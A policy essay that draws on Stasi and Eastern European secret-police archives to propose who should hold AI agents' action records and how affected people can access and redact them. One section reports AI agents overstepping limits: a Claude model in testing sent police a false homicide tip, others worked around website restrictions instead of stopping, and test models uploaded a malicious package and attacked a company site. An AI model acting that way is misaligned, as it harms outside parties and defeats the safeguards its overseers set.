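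These copies were also valuable because the foreign intelligence branch had been allowed to destroy its own paper records. The CIA's microfilms are a major reason archivists can now identify many of its agents. A copy outside the branch's control protected the evidence, though nobody had agreed who should have it or what they could do with it. Another copy, which no law passed in 1991 could retrieve, presumably exists in Moscow, since the Stasi had shared information with the KGB through a joint database.

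As communist Poland's interior minister from 1981, General Czesław Kiszczak was in charge of the secret police. He took files home and kept them there until he died in November 2015. In February 2016 his widow offered to sell documents to the Institute of National Remembrance (IPN), reportedly for 90,000 złoty. Prosecutors and police seized them from the house the same day.

The papers included the file of an informer with the cover name "Bolek" and a pledge bearing Wałęsa's name. Wałęsa has always denied being an informer. The file came with a letter that Kiszczak had written to a state archive in 1996 but never sent, asking it to keep the papers closed until five years after Wałęsa's death. For about twenty years, Kiszczak alone had decided who could see evidence about a former president.

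Polish law already required people to hand over such files, but it relied on the honesty of those with the most to hide, and the IPN's prosecutors could not search a house without grounds for suspicion. An inventory drawn up before Kiszczak left office and held outside the ministry would at least have shown that the file was missing.

### AI companies hold the records of their own conduct

Developers and operators mostly hold their own action records. In the housing office, the people who may have to answer for Anna's fraud label also control the evidence about it. Among the archives, this most resembles the successor service, except that the office would be withholding evidence about itself. Outsiders sometimes get access, as reviewers did with Anthropic's risk report this year, but the company keeps the records.

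A company can also go bankrupt, and its records then become an asset to sell. Character.AI, whose users chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims. The records at stake were chats, which are simpler than an AI agent's action record, but a bankruptcy court could treat either as an asset.

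Character.AI users had reason to think their chats were private. Lawyers at the US Justice Department's bankruptcy office found that a Character.AI chatbot told people it would share nothing without their permission, according to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The lawyers called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that by mid-November Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the proposed sale of user data.

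State attorneys general got involved within days of the bankruptcy filing. Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on the platform, and 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could lift those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for any sale. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft contract included none of them.

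On 16 November, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition signed a contract to buy Character.AI's platform for $10 million. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Character.AI made promises in the contract about users' consent, age checks and minors, but that these expired when the sale closed. The contract also required a court order that would let the chats move without further consent and free the buyer from liability for past conversations.

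A week later, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Each chat was linked to a profile and an IP address, and to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. The buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data.

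The attorneys general also complained that nobody knew who the buyer was. Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder, and the contract named no investors. The company then disclosed that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it, and the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026).

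Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer, arguing that users' information must move with the platform for them to keep their accounts and chat histories. The sale excludes under-18s' accounts and the associated data. A court hearing on the sale is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

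The exclusion is a real concession that the attorneys general had asked for. They had also wanted other sensitive data left out and binding conditions on the buyer, but the company's announcement mentions only that the buyer "is committed to" high safety and privacy standards. The exclusion may miss children who gave a false age, because it depends on the company knowing who is under 18. It also doesn't protect the friends and relatives whom adult users talked about.

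Records can also survive in models trained on them. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale of the company's models as well as its data until it knew how the company had built the models. If the company trained a model on a child's chats, excluding the chats from the sale would not remove them from the model.

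Under German law, a private holder of Stasi files had to prove ownership to keep them, and the people in the files had rights no matter who held them, whereas in the Character.AI case the company could offer the records for sale from the start, and the people in them had to rely on public officials to object.

### Other possible custodians

Four alternatives could take the records, or at least sole control of them, away from the operator. No archive has tried any of them on AI logs, so what follows is inference from the failures above.

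**A regulator** would survive an operator's bankruptcy and has no obvious reason to hide a company's mistakes. It is less independent when the operator is a public body, like the housing office. A regulator that collected everything AI agents read would also create a huge state archive on people who had done nothing wrong. One theft like the CIA's would expose all of it, and a later government could change the rules on its use. A regulator is therefore better placed to inspect records than to store them all.

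**An escrow holder** is an independent company that keeps something on behalf of others and releases it under agreed conditions. Software suppliers already use escrow so that customers can get the source code if the supplier fails. The operator of an AI agent would deposit each action record shortly after the agent acted, and could not change it afterwards. But the operator would normally choose and pay the escrow company, which could also be sold. The contract would have to specify that the records belong to neither company, and the law would have to make that binding in a bankruptcy.

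**Split custody** means that nobody can read the records alone, because the software encrypts them and divides the key between holders. With only two holders, either could block access by refusing or by destroying its part of the key, much as the SRI blocked the Romanian council. Three holders are safer if any two of them can open the records.

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several holders. Suppose the key is the number 7. The software draws a straight line that starts at height 7 and rises by a random amount at each step, say 3. After one, two and three steps the line is at heights 10, 13 and 16, and each holder gets one of these points. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point is not enough because countless lines run through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which a single point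 gives no information about the key.

The housing office, an escrow company and an independent ombudsman could each hold one of the three parts of the key. If the office refused to cooperate, the other two could still open Anna's record. If the escrow company were sold, the buyer would get encrypted data and one part of the key, which is useless alone. At least two of the three should also store the encrypted records, since the key is useless without them. If each record has its own key, deletion is easier too, because destroying two of the key's three parts makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including stolen ones.

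**A copy for the user** would protect against an operator that destroys its records, but the user of the housing office's agent is the office, so Anna would not get the copy. Giving her a full copy would expose Ben's complaint and her sister's illness, and the copy might end up, like Kiszczak's papers, with whoever cleared out her house. She could instead get a receipt with the date and fingerprint of each entry about her, but none of the contents. If the office later changed or removed an entry, she could show that something was wrong, but she could not recover the entry from the receipt.

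| Custodian | If the operator wants to hide something | If someone steals the store | If a company fails or is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | It can delete or alter records | One operator's records exposed | The buyer may get the records |
| Regulator | Safe, unless the state is the operator | Many operators' records exposed | Safe |
| Escrow holder | Safe once deposited | Many operators' records exposed | Depends on contract and law |
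| Three holders, any two can open | Safe once deposited | Thief gets unreadable data | Buyer gets one part of the key |
| Receipt for the affected party | She can detect changes but not undo them | Thief gets no contents | She still has the receipt |

Split custody with receipts guards against most of these failures. It is too cumbersome to use for every calendar entry, so operators should reserve it for actions that seriously affect someone, such as labeling them as fraudulent.

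It also leaves some problems unsolved. The operator writes the record before anyone encrypts it, and could leave things out or keep a readable copy. Article 8 suggests a compromise in which the office could keep a working copy for as long as a specific task requires, while the deposited version counts as the original. Anyone who lawfully opens a record can also take it and keep it, as Kiszczak did. The holders should therefore log who opens each record and what they take, and require that person to return or delete it by a set date.

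## What may people learn from records about themselves?

Article 3 of Germany's Stasi Records Act gives everyone the right to ask the Stasi archive whether it has records about them, to read those records and to get copies. People the Stasi deliberately spied on do not have to say why they want to know. Anna, the tenant whom the housing office's AI agent marked as "possible fraud", would need a similar right, and the German procedure is a good guide to making it work.

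### A request to the Stasi archive

Applicants write to the archive and prove their identity, so that people can't order a neighbour's file. A local authority or the archive can confirm it, and people with a German identity card can apply online. The archive received 14,930 online applications between July 2023 and June 2025, according to the Bundesarchiv.

The archive also needs clues from applicants to find their records. The Bundesarchiv's *Information for Private Individuals* asks about past jobs, correspondence and anything else that made them think the Stasi was interested in them, including letters that disappeared. The department that inspected the post kept some original letters that never reached their recipients, so a missing letter may still be in its card index.

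Archivists then search by name. They often have to check both the F 16 and F 22 cards, because the Stasi kept people's real names separate from the type of file it had on them to limit what its own staff could learn.

The first search finds nothing in about 40 per cent of cases. The applicant may still appear in somebody else's file, and can ask for a search there by naming the other person and explaining why the Stasi might have recorded them together. Archivists ran about 7,500 of these extra searches in the two years to June 2025, but they can refuse if the work is out of proportion to the applicant's interest. Applying again after a few years may also be worthwhile, because the archive is still cataloguing. About a quarter of applications are repeats.

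Archivists black out passages about other people before anyone sees a file, but leave in the names of Stasi officers and informers. Only about 300 people a year now read their files in a reading room. Most people instead receive copies, by post or as a download that stays available for four weeks. Copies are more convenient, but someone reading at home has no archivist beside them to explain the Stasi's codes.

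The file usually gives only an informer's cover name. To learn the real name, a reader must make a second request, and the archive provides the name if the records identify the person beyond doubt. It can now do this for over 64 per cent of cover names, and it received about 5,000 such requests in the two years to June 2025. Under Article 13 of the act, the archive may not withhold a name to protect the informer. The article also applies to people who were not informers but denounced someone in writing, if what they wrote could have harmed that person.

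An exception protects people for what they reported while under 18. If a schoolgirl signed a pledge at sixteen and kept reporting as an adult, it covers only what she reported as a minor.

### How long it takes, and who else can ask

Citizens had made about 3.5 million requests by June 2025, and about 17,000 were still open. More than two million people have gained access. That is fewer than the number of requests, partly because many people applied more than once and many searches found nothing.

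The archive replies within three to six months to applicants who have no file or only an index card. Applicants who have a file may wait up to 15 months for it, down from 18. The archive gives priority to people who need their files for rehabilitation or compensation, or to clear themselves of accusations of working for the Stasi. It also speeds up requests from people over 80 and people with life-threatening illnesses.

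The archive has received about 41,000 requests of all kinds a year since 2021, and the German government expects a marked rise in 2026 because of changes to victim compensation laws. *SED-Opferbeauftragte fordert leichteren Zugang zu Stasi-Unterlagen* (2026) reports that Evelyn Zupke, the federal commissioner for victims of the East German dictatorship, called in November for easier access for those affected. Even a 15-month wait is long for people who were already adults when the Stasi spied on them.

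Different applicants have different rights:

| Who asks | What they can see | What they must show | Fee for viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Records about themselves | Identity | None |
| Third party | Information about themselves in someone else's file | Identity, and details that help archivists find it | None |
| Near relative of someone dead or missing | Records needed for an accepted purpose | Family relationship and purpose | None |
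| Former Stasi officer or informer | Their own personnel or informer's file | Identity | €76.69 |

The odd amount in the last row is 150 Deutschmarks converted into euros. Former staff also pay 10 cents for each page copied, compared with 3 cents for other people. More importantly, they can read the reports they wrote only if they have a legitimate reason that isn't outweighed by the privacy of the people in those reports. This rule would suit Clara, the caseworker who approved Anna's fraud label. She may need the record to defend herself if someone accuses her of carelessness, but approving the label once should not entitle her to browse Anna's records forever.

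**Relatives** do not inherit a dead person's rights. Spouses, children, grandchildren, parents and siblings can apply to clear a dead relative's name, to find out what happened to them, or for another reason connected with what the regime did. More distant relatives, such as uncles and nieces, can apply only if no closer ones are available, and for fewer reasons. The archive refuses requests that are really about property, a family quarrel or genealogy, and those where the dead person clearly did not want relatives to see the file. Relatives made 25 per cent of the applications in the two years to June 2025, and the share is growing as the people in the files die.

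AI operators will also have to handle requests from relatives. If Anna died, her sister might want to know whether the fraud label had kept Anna from getting a flat. Under rules like Germany's, the sister could see what she needs to answer that, but not everything the agent had read about Anna.

### Hungary and Romania

Hungary's Historical Office at first gave people copies of their files without the informers' names. A 2003 law created the present Historical Archives and let people who had been under surveillance learn who had informed on them. The archive could name an informer only if it could identify that person from the files that the security services had handed over. The database that Hungary opened in 2026, by contrast, is for the general public.

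Romania's 1999 law also promised people their own files and the names of those who had contributed to them. But the SRI still held the files, so applicants had to wait for it to release them. Nicolae Haralambie asked for his file in 2002. The files council confirmed in 2003 that the Securitate had kept one on him, but did not invite him to read it until 2008.

Haralambie took Romania to the European Court of Human Rights over his six-year wait to see his file. The government blamed the delay partly on a wrong date of birth in the file. In *Haralambie v. Romania* (2009), the court ruled that neither the number of files nor the faults in the archive system could justify the wait, especially for a man of his age. It found that Romania had breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

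The court ruled that a state holding such files must give people an effective and accessible procedure for obtaining the relevant information about themselves within a reasonable time. A legal right that people cannot use in practice is not enough. In 2012 the court found against Poland in a similar case.

The convention binds states, so it would apply more directly to a city housing office than to a private company, but the reasoning is useful for both. An operator that stores millions of log entries with no way to find the ones about Anna would be in much the same position as Romania. The system's inability to search for them would be a poor excuse, because the operator chose the system. To prevent snooping, the operator could store an index of names separately from the logs and restrict it to the few people who answer access requests.

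### People who chose not to read their files

Some people who could read their Stasi files have decided not to, perhaps to avoid a discovery like Vera Wollenberger's. Wollenberger, a dissident who later took the name Lengsfeld, learned after 1990 that her husband was one of the informers who had reported on her, and she divorced him.

For *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (2022), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the historian Dagmar Ellerbrock questioned more than a hundred people who believed the Stasi had a file on them but had chosen not to read it, and interviewed some of them at length. They estimate that millions of people have made the same choice. Respondents most often said that the contents no longer mattered to their lives. Many also feared learning that a colleague, friend or relative had informed on them, and some worried they would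 find it hard to trust people afterwards.

The sample is too small to show how common each reason is among everyone who has left a file unread. People were also explaining a decision they might have made decades earlier, and it is easier to tell a researcher that the file no longer matters than to admit having feared that a brother had informed on them. Still, the reasons are sensible, because a file can destroy a marriage or a friendship without telling its reader anything useful.

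Medicine already recognises a right not to know. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine entitles people to the information collected about their health, but requires doctors to respect a wish not to know it. This right matters most for things like genetic tests, where a result can be frightening and there may be no treatment.

German law protects people who don't want to know what is in their Stasi files, mainly by leaving it to them to ask. The archive does not write to citizens when it finds their file. Readers must also ask separately for informers' real names, so someone can read what the Stasi knew about their plans to emigrate without finding out which friend passed it on.

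But the reason people gave most often for not reading their Stasi files is weaker for AI action records. The Stasi no longer exists, while Anna's fraud label is still on her file and her next landlord may see it. She can't challenge the label if she doesn't know about it. However, she may well prefer not to know what her neighbour Ben wrote about her, since she has to live next to him. A right not to be told should therefore apply more readily to the evidence behind an action than to the action itself.

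Relying on Anna to ask for the records is also impractical, because she has no particular reason to think that an AI agent read her repair request, let alone that it wrote to her landlord. East Germans, by contrast, knew that the Stasi existed, and many had good reason to suspect that it was watching them.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI agent that Anthropic was testing, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, the model's developer, had told it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026). One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, where the agent filled in and submitted a form as though it might know something about a murder listed there.

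The police marked the tip as spam. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that they learned where it had come from only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the agent had sent it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable and said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families", according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also emphasises the months of silence.

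Anthropic published its own report on 9 October, two days after telling the police. The tip was one of several unintended actions that Claude models had taken on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In a separate incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations.

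Anthropic had reported earlier cases in September, after searching 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had configured the tests wrongly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected.

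Anthropic deserves some credit for investigating and for publishing what it found. The recipients would have had great difficulty finding out for themselves. The police saw the tip as another piece of spam, and nothing they have described would have enabled them to tell that software had written it. They found out only because the company that had caused the problem still had its records, searched them and decided to contact them.

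The police were also unusually easy to notify, because Anthropic could look up which website the agent had used and contact its owner. If the tip had accused a named man, he would also have been affected, but he might not have heard about it unless the police questioned him. The victim's relatives had an interest in knowing that somebody had sent the police false information about the case, but it is unclear whose job it would be to tell them.

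### What European law offers

Article 15 of the GDPR is the closest European equivalent to the right to see a Stasi file. Anna can ask the housing office, without giving a reason, whether it is processing her personal data. If it is, the office must give her a copy and tell her what it uses the data for, where it came from, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. The office normally has a month to answer, or three for a complex request, and cannot usually charge a fee. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the office might have to remove Ben's name or the note on her sister's illness.

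Rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make Article 15 more useful for action records than it may look:

- **Recipients.** In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the court decided that people can generally insist on the actual identity of those who received their data. The office would therefore have to tell Anna that the e-mail went to her landlord, and not just to "housing partners".
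- **Log entries.** A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S, who had also worked there, asked who had looked at his data. The court ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to know when staff had done so and why, but not usually their names, unless he needed those to exercise his rights. Anna could probably learn when the agent opened her records, but not necessarily that it was Clara who approved the label.

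The second ruling is much more lenient toward employees than German law is toward informers. That seems right, because Clara was doing an ordinary job under her employer's rules. The office should still have to answer for what she approved.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but the office could argue that Clara's click made this a human decision. A 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA makes that argument harder. The court treated a computer-generated score as a decision in itself because lenders relied on it heavily. If caseworkers approve nearly everything the agent proposes, Anna's lawyer could argue that the fraud label was also a decision in itself.

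All of this depends on Anna asking. Article 14 of the GDPR requires an organisation that gets someone's personal data from another source to inform that person, but it has wide exceptions, including when doing so would take disproportionate effort. The information it requires is also fairly general. Anna could receive a lawful privacy notice saying that the office uses software to detect fraud and still not know that it had labelled her.

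**Article 86 of the EU AI Act** adds a right to an explanation when an operator bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk AI system. The person can ask the operator for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in the act. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

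Another provision, Article 26(11), would help Anna know that she should ask. It requires operators to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. But the EU has postponed that part of the act until December 2027. Although Article 86 is in a different chapter, it depends on the postponed rules about which systems count as high-risk, so it probably won't be much use to people before then either.

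Even when both provisions apply, they may not cover Anna's case. The list includes AI agents that decide who gets public benefits, but it may not include those that handle repair requests. Article 86 wouldn't cover the false tip to the police even if it had happened in Europe, because sending a tip isn't a decision about anyone.

### Telling affected parties without being asked

The people who build AI agents have paid little attention to this problem, judging by what they publish. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of the 63, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described logs or other traces of its actions. Only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action. Only one clearly described how somebody could challenge an action, and it was about AI systems in general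 rather than agents.

Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their detail, so these numbers don't come from a representative sample. One person did most of the classifying, and no second reader checked it. Companies may also have complaint procedures that they don't describe in public, but an undisclosed procedure is of little use to people outside the company, like Anna.

Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each kind of reader a different view of the same action record. Developers would see every step and error, while auditors would see permissions, policies and overrides. An affected party would see only the action that involved them, the claimed basis for it, the organisation responsible and how to seek a remedy. Every view would carry the same identifier, so that a complaint can be matched to the right record. People should be able to complain without access to the operator's system or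 a copy of the original request.

In Anna's case, the view could be a short letter telling her that on a certain date the office's AI agent marked her as "possible fraud" and e-mailed her landlord, and that a caseworker approved this. It would include a one-sentence reason, a reference number, a named office to contact and a deadline for challenging the label. It would leave out Ben's complaint and her sister's illness. Anna could then ask for the evidence, or challenge the label without reading the evidence. This keeps the best feature of the German procedure, letting people decide how much to read, without leaving Anna to guess that there is something to ask about.

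Shi and DiFranzo have not tried their proposal on affected people, and the letter is an inference from it and from the archives. It also raises some difficulties:

- **Too many notices.** An agent may open thousands of records a day, and people would soon ignore a letter about each one. A sensible threshold is whether the agent changed something about a person or told someone else about them. Reading the note on Anna's sister would not normally qualify, although she could still ask.
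- **Genuine investigations.** If Anna really were committing fraud, an immediate letter could warn her to destroy the evidence. The office could delay it, but somebody outside the team should have to agree, and the delay should have an end date. Otherwise "under investigation" would become an excuse for never telling anyone.
- **Finding the person.** Operators often have no address for the people their agents affect, and collecting one just in case would mean gathering more personal data.

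The operator can partly solve the last difficulty by putting the identifier on whatever the agent sends out. If every e-mail and web form from an AI agent carried a reference number and a contact address, the recipient could ask about it straight away. Anna's landlord could show her the e-mail, and she would know where to complain. With those details, the Philadelphia police could have called Anthropic on 18 July.

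## How are other people in the same record protected?

A page of a Stasi file often mentions several people. The person who asked for the file wants to read all of it, but the others may not want anyone to read about them. German archivists therefore decide what role each person has on the page, and hide or show information according to that role.

### Four roles

Article 6 of the Stasi Records Act defines the roles (English edition from the Federal Commissioner for the Stasi Records). The table's last column shows what happens when someone else asks for a copy of their own file.

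| Role | Who has it | In someone else's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Person concerned | Someone about whom the Stasi deliberately gathered information | Hidden |
| Third party | Anyone else about whom it collected information | Hidden |
| Employee | Full-time staff, and informers, who agreed to supply information | Name or cover name visible |
| Beneficiary | Someone the Stasi substantially helped, shielded from prosecution or knowingly allowed to commit crimes | Visible, since the act doesn't require hiding it |

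Under Article 6(8), archivists decide a person's role separately for each piece of information, according to the purpose for which the Stasi recorded it. Suppose the Stasi bugged a teacher's flat in 1975 to find out about her politics, and recruited her in 1980. She is a person concerned in the transcripts from 1975 and an informer in the reports she wrote from 1980 onwards. If a colleague's file mentions that she once came to dinner, she is a third party on that page.

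Under the act, information that officers gathered only to recruit or supervise an informer doesn't make the informer a person concerned. Without this exception, almost every informer could claim to be a victim of spying, because the Stasi secretly checked candidates before approaching them.

### What archivists black out

Archivists sometimes black out whole pages. If someone reads the original papers, they cover the pages in question or provide blackened copies instead.

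The Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* gives invented examples from its guidelines for research and media requests. In one, a Stasi officer reports that the public prosecutor Peter Scharf followed the Stasi's guidance on the charges in a case, and adds that Scharf is married with two children and likes sailing. A researcher may read how Scharf handled the case because he was acting as a public official. The archive redacts the details about his family and hobby because they have nothing to do with his office, even though they aren't embarrassing. For those details, he counts as a "person concerned".

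Another example is an informer whom the Stasi sent to watch an apprentices' hostel in Halle. His file contains praise for the objectivity of his reports, but it also describes him as drinking and making indecent advances to women. His name or cover name and his work for the Stasi stay visible, but that work didn't make his whole private life public. This case is harder than Scharf's because the officer wrote about the drinking to explain why the Stasi was dropping the informer, so one could argue that it also belongs to his work.

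Archivists differ in what they choose to hide. Staadt (2018), in *Stasibehördenmurks*, complains that 460 caseworkers at the Stasi records agency often blackened papers according to their own reading of the law. They hid the name of a cat and the names of foreign ambassadors, which anyone could look up. A caseworker replaced "God" with a letter in an informer's 1981 report that a young Christian felt called by God to work in a home for disabled people. The agency also released the same photograph of a British military vehicle once with blurring and once without.

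Staadt's most serious example concerns a Stasi officer whose men beat confessions out of border policemen in 1952. Caseworkers blacked out the passage about the mistreatment and restored it only after researchers appealed to a head of department. His examples show that redaction can protect the wrong person, and that two readers can get different versions of the same page for no good reason. They don't show how often such mistakes happened, because Staadt wanted the agency abolished and picked them to embarrass it.

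### Why the originals stay intact

The act originally would have let people the Stasi had spied on have their data removed from the records and card indexes, not just hidden from readers, from January 1999. This provision appears in the BStU's *Stasi Files Act*, the Stasi files agency's English translation of an earlier version of the act, with exceptions for evidence, research and pending requests.

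Parliament kept postponing the date when people could start having their data removed from the files, and it dropped that right in 2002. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Stasi-Unterlagen-Gesetzes* (2002), the bill that proposed dropping it, gives several reasons. Removing one person's data would often have destroyed information that another person had a right to see. The altered papers would have lost their value as evidence. Archivists also used names and dates of birth to connect papers stored in different places, so removing them would have broken those connections.

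All these reasons apply to AI action records. If the housing office deleted Ben's complaint to protect him, Anna could no longer show what the agent had based the fraud label on. It is better to keep one complete original, under the custody and deletion rules discussed earlier, and make a separate redacted copy for each reader.

### Helmut Kohl's files

Politicians are a hard case for this method because the public has a legitimate interest in what they did in office, even if the Stasi found it out by spying on them. The Stasi collected more than 7,000 pages on Helmut Kohl, the chancellor who led West Germany into unification, according to The Irish Times' *Stasi files on Kohl released but many secrets remain*. Journalists hoped to learn more from telephone taps from 1982 to 1989 about the party funding scandal that had damaged him.

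At the time, the act allowed the archive to release papers about politicians' official work, but not if the politicians were persons concerned or third parties. The archive had understood this exception as protecting only their private lives. Kohl sued, and on 8 March 2002 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the exception also covered papers about their official work. The Stasi had spied on Kohl, so he was a person concerned and the archive needed his consent.

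According to the 2002 bill, that reading left very little of the rule, because any politician in the files who hadn't worked for the Stasi or benefited from it had to be a person concerned or a third party. Since the dead can't consent, papers on dead politicians would have stayed closed permanently.

Parliament changed the law in September 2002 to let the archive release information about a public figure's official role without consent, unless that person's legitimate interests outweighed the public's. The archive had to notify the person beforehand and consider any objections.

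The commissioner went to court to establish that the new law overrode Kohl's earlier victory. In June 2004 the Federal Administrative Court agreed, but interpreted the law narrowly. Journalists could not get anything the Stasi had obtained by bugging rooms, tapping telephones or opening letters, or any reports and analyses based on those sources, according to DW's *Court Hands Partial Victory To Kohl in Stasi Case* (2004). Researchers could see such material in exceptional cases.

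The court also ruled that if a document did not indicate a harmless source for a piece of information, the archive had to presume that the Stasi had violated somebody's rights to get it. The act restricted information that *recognisably* came from a violation. In its 2005 report, published by the Bundestag, the archive argued that the court had reversed this rule and made even commonplace facts suspect.

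The agency was a party to the case, so its view of the ruling isn't neutral. It admitted that requests from researchers and journalists had not fallen. In March 2005 it released 1,071 pages on Kohl, who had by then dropped his objections. The presumption seems fair to people like Kohl, who could hardly prove how the Stasi had obtained a piece of information. But it meant the archive had to withhold harmless material whenever the Stasi had not noted a source.

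The ruling also improved how the archive consulted public figures. Before, the archive blacked out the passages it planned to withhold and then showed them the papers. Now it marked those passages in colour and left them readable, so that they could agree to their release. The housing office could do the same with Anna's sister, who might agree to let Anna read a note about an illness Anna already knows about.

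### Four versions of Anna's record

The rest of the housing office example is inference, since no archive has redacted an AI action record in this way. Suppose Ben's complaint says he heard two people in Anna's flat at night. The office has the note about her sister's illness because Anna sent it to explain why a repair was urgent. The agent's reasoning trace reads: "Neighbour hears two people. Sister ill, may have moved in. Undeclared occupant?"

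| Entry | Anna sees | Ben sees | The landlord sees | An outside researcher sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's repair request | All of it | Nothing | Nothing | "A tenant asked for a repair" |
| Ben's complaint | "Someone reported hearing two people at night" | All of it, and the date the agent opened it | Nothing | "A complaint about noise" |
| Note on the sister | That the agent read it; the contents only if her sister agrees | Nothing | Nothing | "Health information about a relative" |
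| Reasoning trace | "[Someone] hears two people. [Hidden]. Undeclared occupant?" | Nothing | Nothing | The steps, with people and illness described in general terms |
| Fraud label | All of it | Nothing | What the e-mail told him, and any correction | "Fraud label applied" |
| E-mail to the landlord | All of it | Nothing | All of it | The text without names |
| Clara's approval | "A caseworker approved this", and the time | Nothing | Nothing | The job title, and how long the caseworker took |

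Anna gets the most information because the record is mainly about her. She can see that the office suspected an undeclared occupant, partly because of a report about noise. She can respond to that suspicion without knowing who made the report.

Ben doesn't learn that his complaint led to a fraud label, because that is information about Anna. The German act has no separate role for someone who, like the landlord, received a damaging message. The landlord already has the e-mail, so hiding it from him would be pointless. But he needs to see any correction, or he will go on believing the label after the office has withdrawn it.

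The researcher's version omits the names but keeps the details needed to study how the office works, such as how long Clara spent on the approval. The exact date and street could still identify Anna, so this version should give only the month and city.

### Is Ben an informer?

Anna can learn Ben's name if he counts as an informer, but the office must hide it if he is a third party. Article 6 seems at first to make him a third party, since he never agreed to inform on anyone.

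The right in Article 13(5) to learn informers' names also covers the names of people who merely denounced someone in writing. If Ben wrote to an office about Anna, and the office's AI agent used what he wrote against her, the rule taken literally would give Anna his name.

There are also good reasons to tell people who reported them. If Ben has been feuding with Anna for years, the office should know that. Anna is the person most likely to mention it, but she won't know it's relevant unless she knows the report came from him. The GDPR's limited right to know the source of one's data also supports disclosure.

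The case for hiding Ben's name is stronger. Parliament wrote Article 13(5) for people who had denounced others to a secret police that could imprison the accused or wreck their careers. Ben only complained about noise, and the agent inferred possible fraud from the two voices. If tenants expected an AI agent to reuse their complaints and expose them as accusers, many would stop complaining.

Article 6(8) supports this conclusion if the office judges Ben's role, as it should, by the purpose for which he gave the information. The office recorded his complaint to deal with noise, and the agent later copied it into the action record while considering fraud. If the office judged his role by that second purpose, Ben would look like a source in a fraud investigation, although he did nothing differently.

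Ben should be treated as a third party by default, so that Anna can see the substance of his report but not his name. That default shouldn't protect him if he lied deliberately. If Anna has evidence that the report was false and needs the name for a legal claim, somebody outside the housing office should decide whether she gets it. The same person should decide whether to release the name if Ben had explicitly accused her of fraud, since he would then have known what the office might do with the accusation.

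Anna may still guess that it was Ben, because only a few people can hear through her walls. Redaction can't prevent this without also hiding the claim she needs to answer. The office could at least refuse to confirm her guess.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The largest recent dispute about redacting AI records comes from the copyright case between OpenAI and publishers including the New York Times. The publishers wanted evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. According to OpenAI's court brief (2025), the publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million.

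The sample was drawn at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It excluded conversations from business and university customers and from companies that connect their own software to the models. OpenAI then de-identified the conversations. In its brief, OpenAI says only that the process was "designed to remove personally identifiable information" and refers the court to a separate declaration for details.

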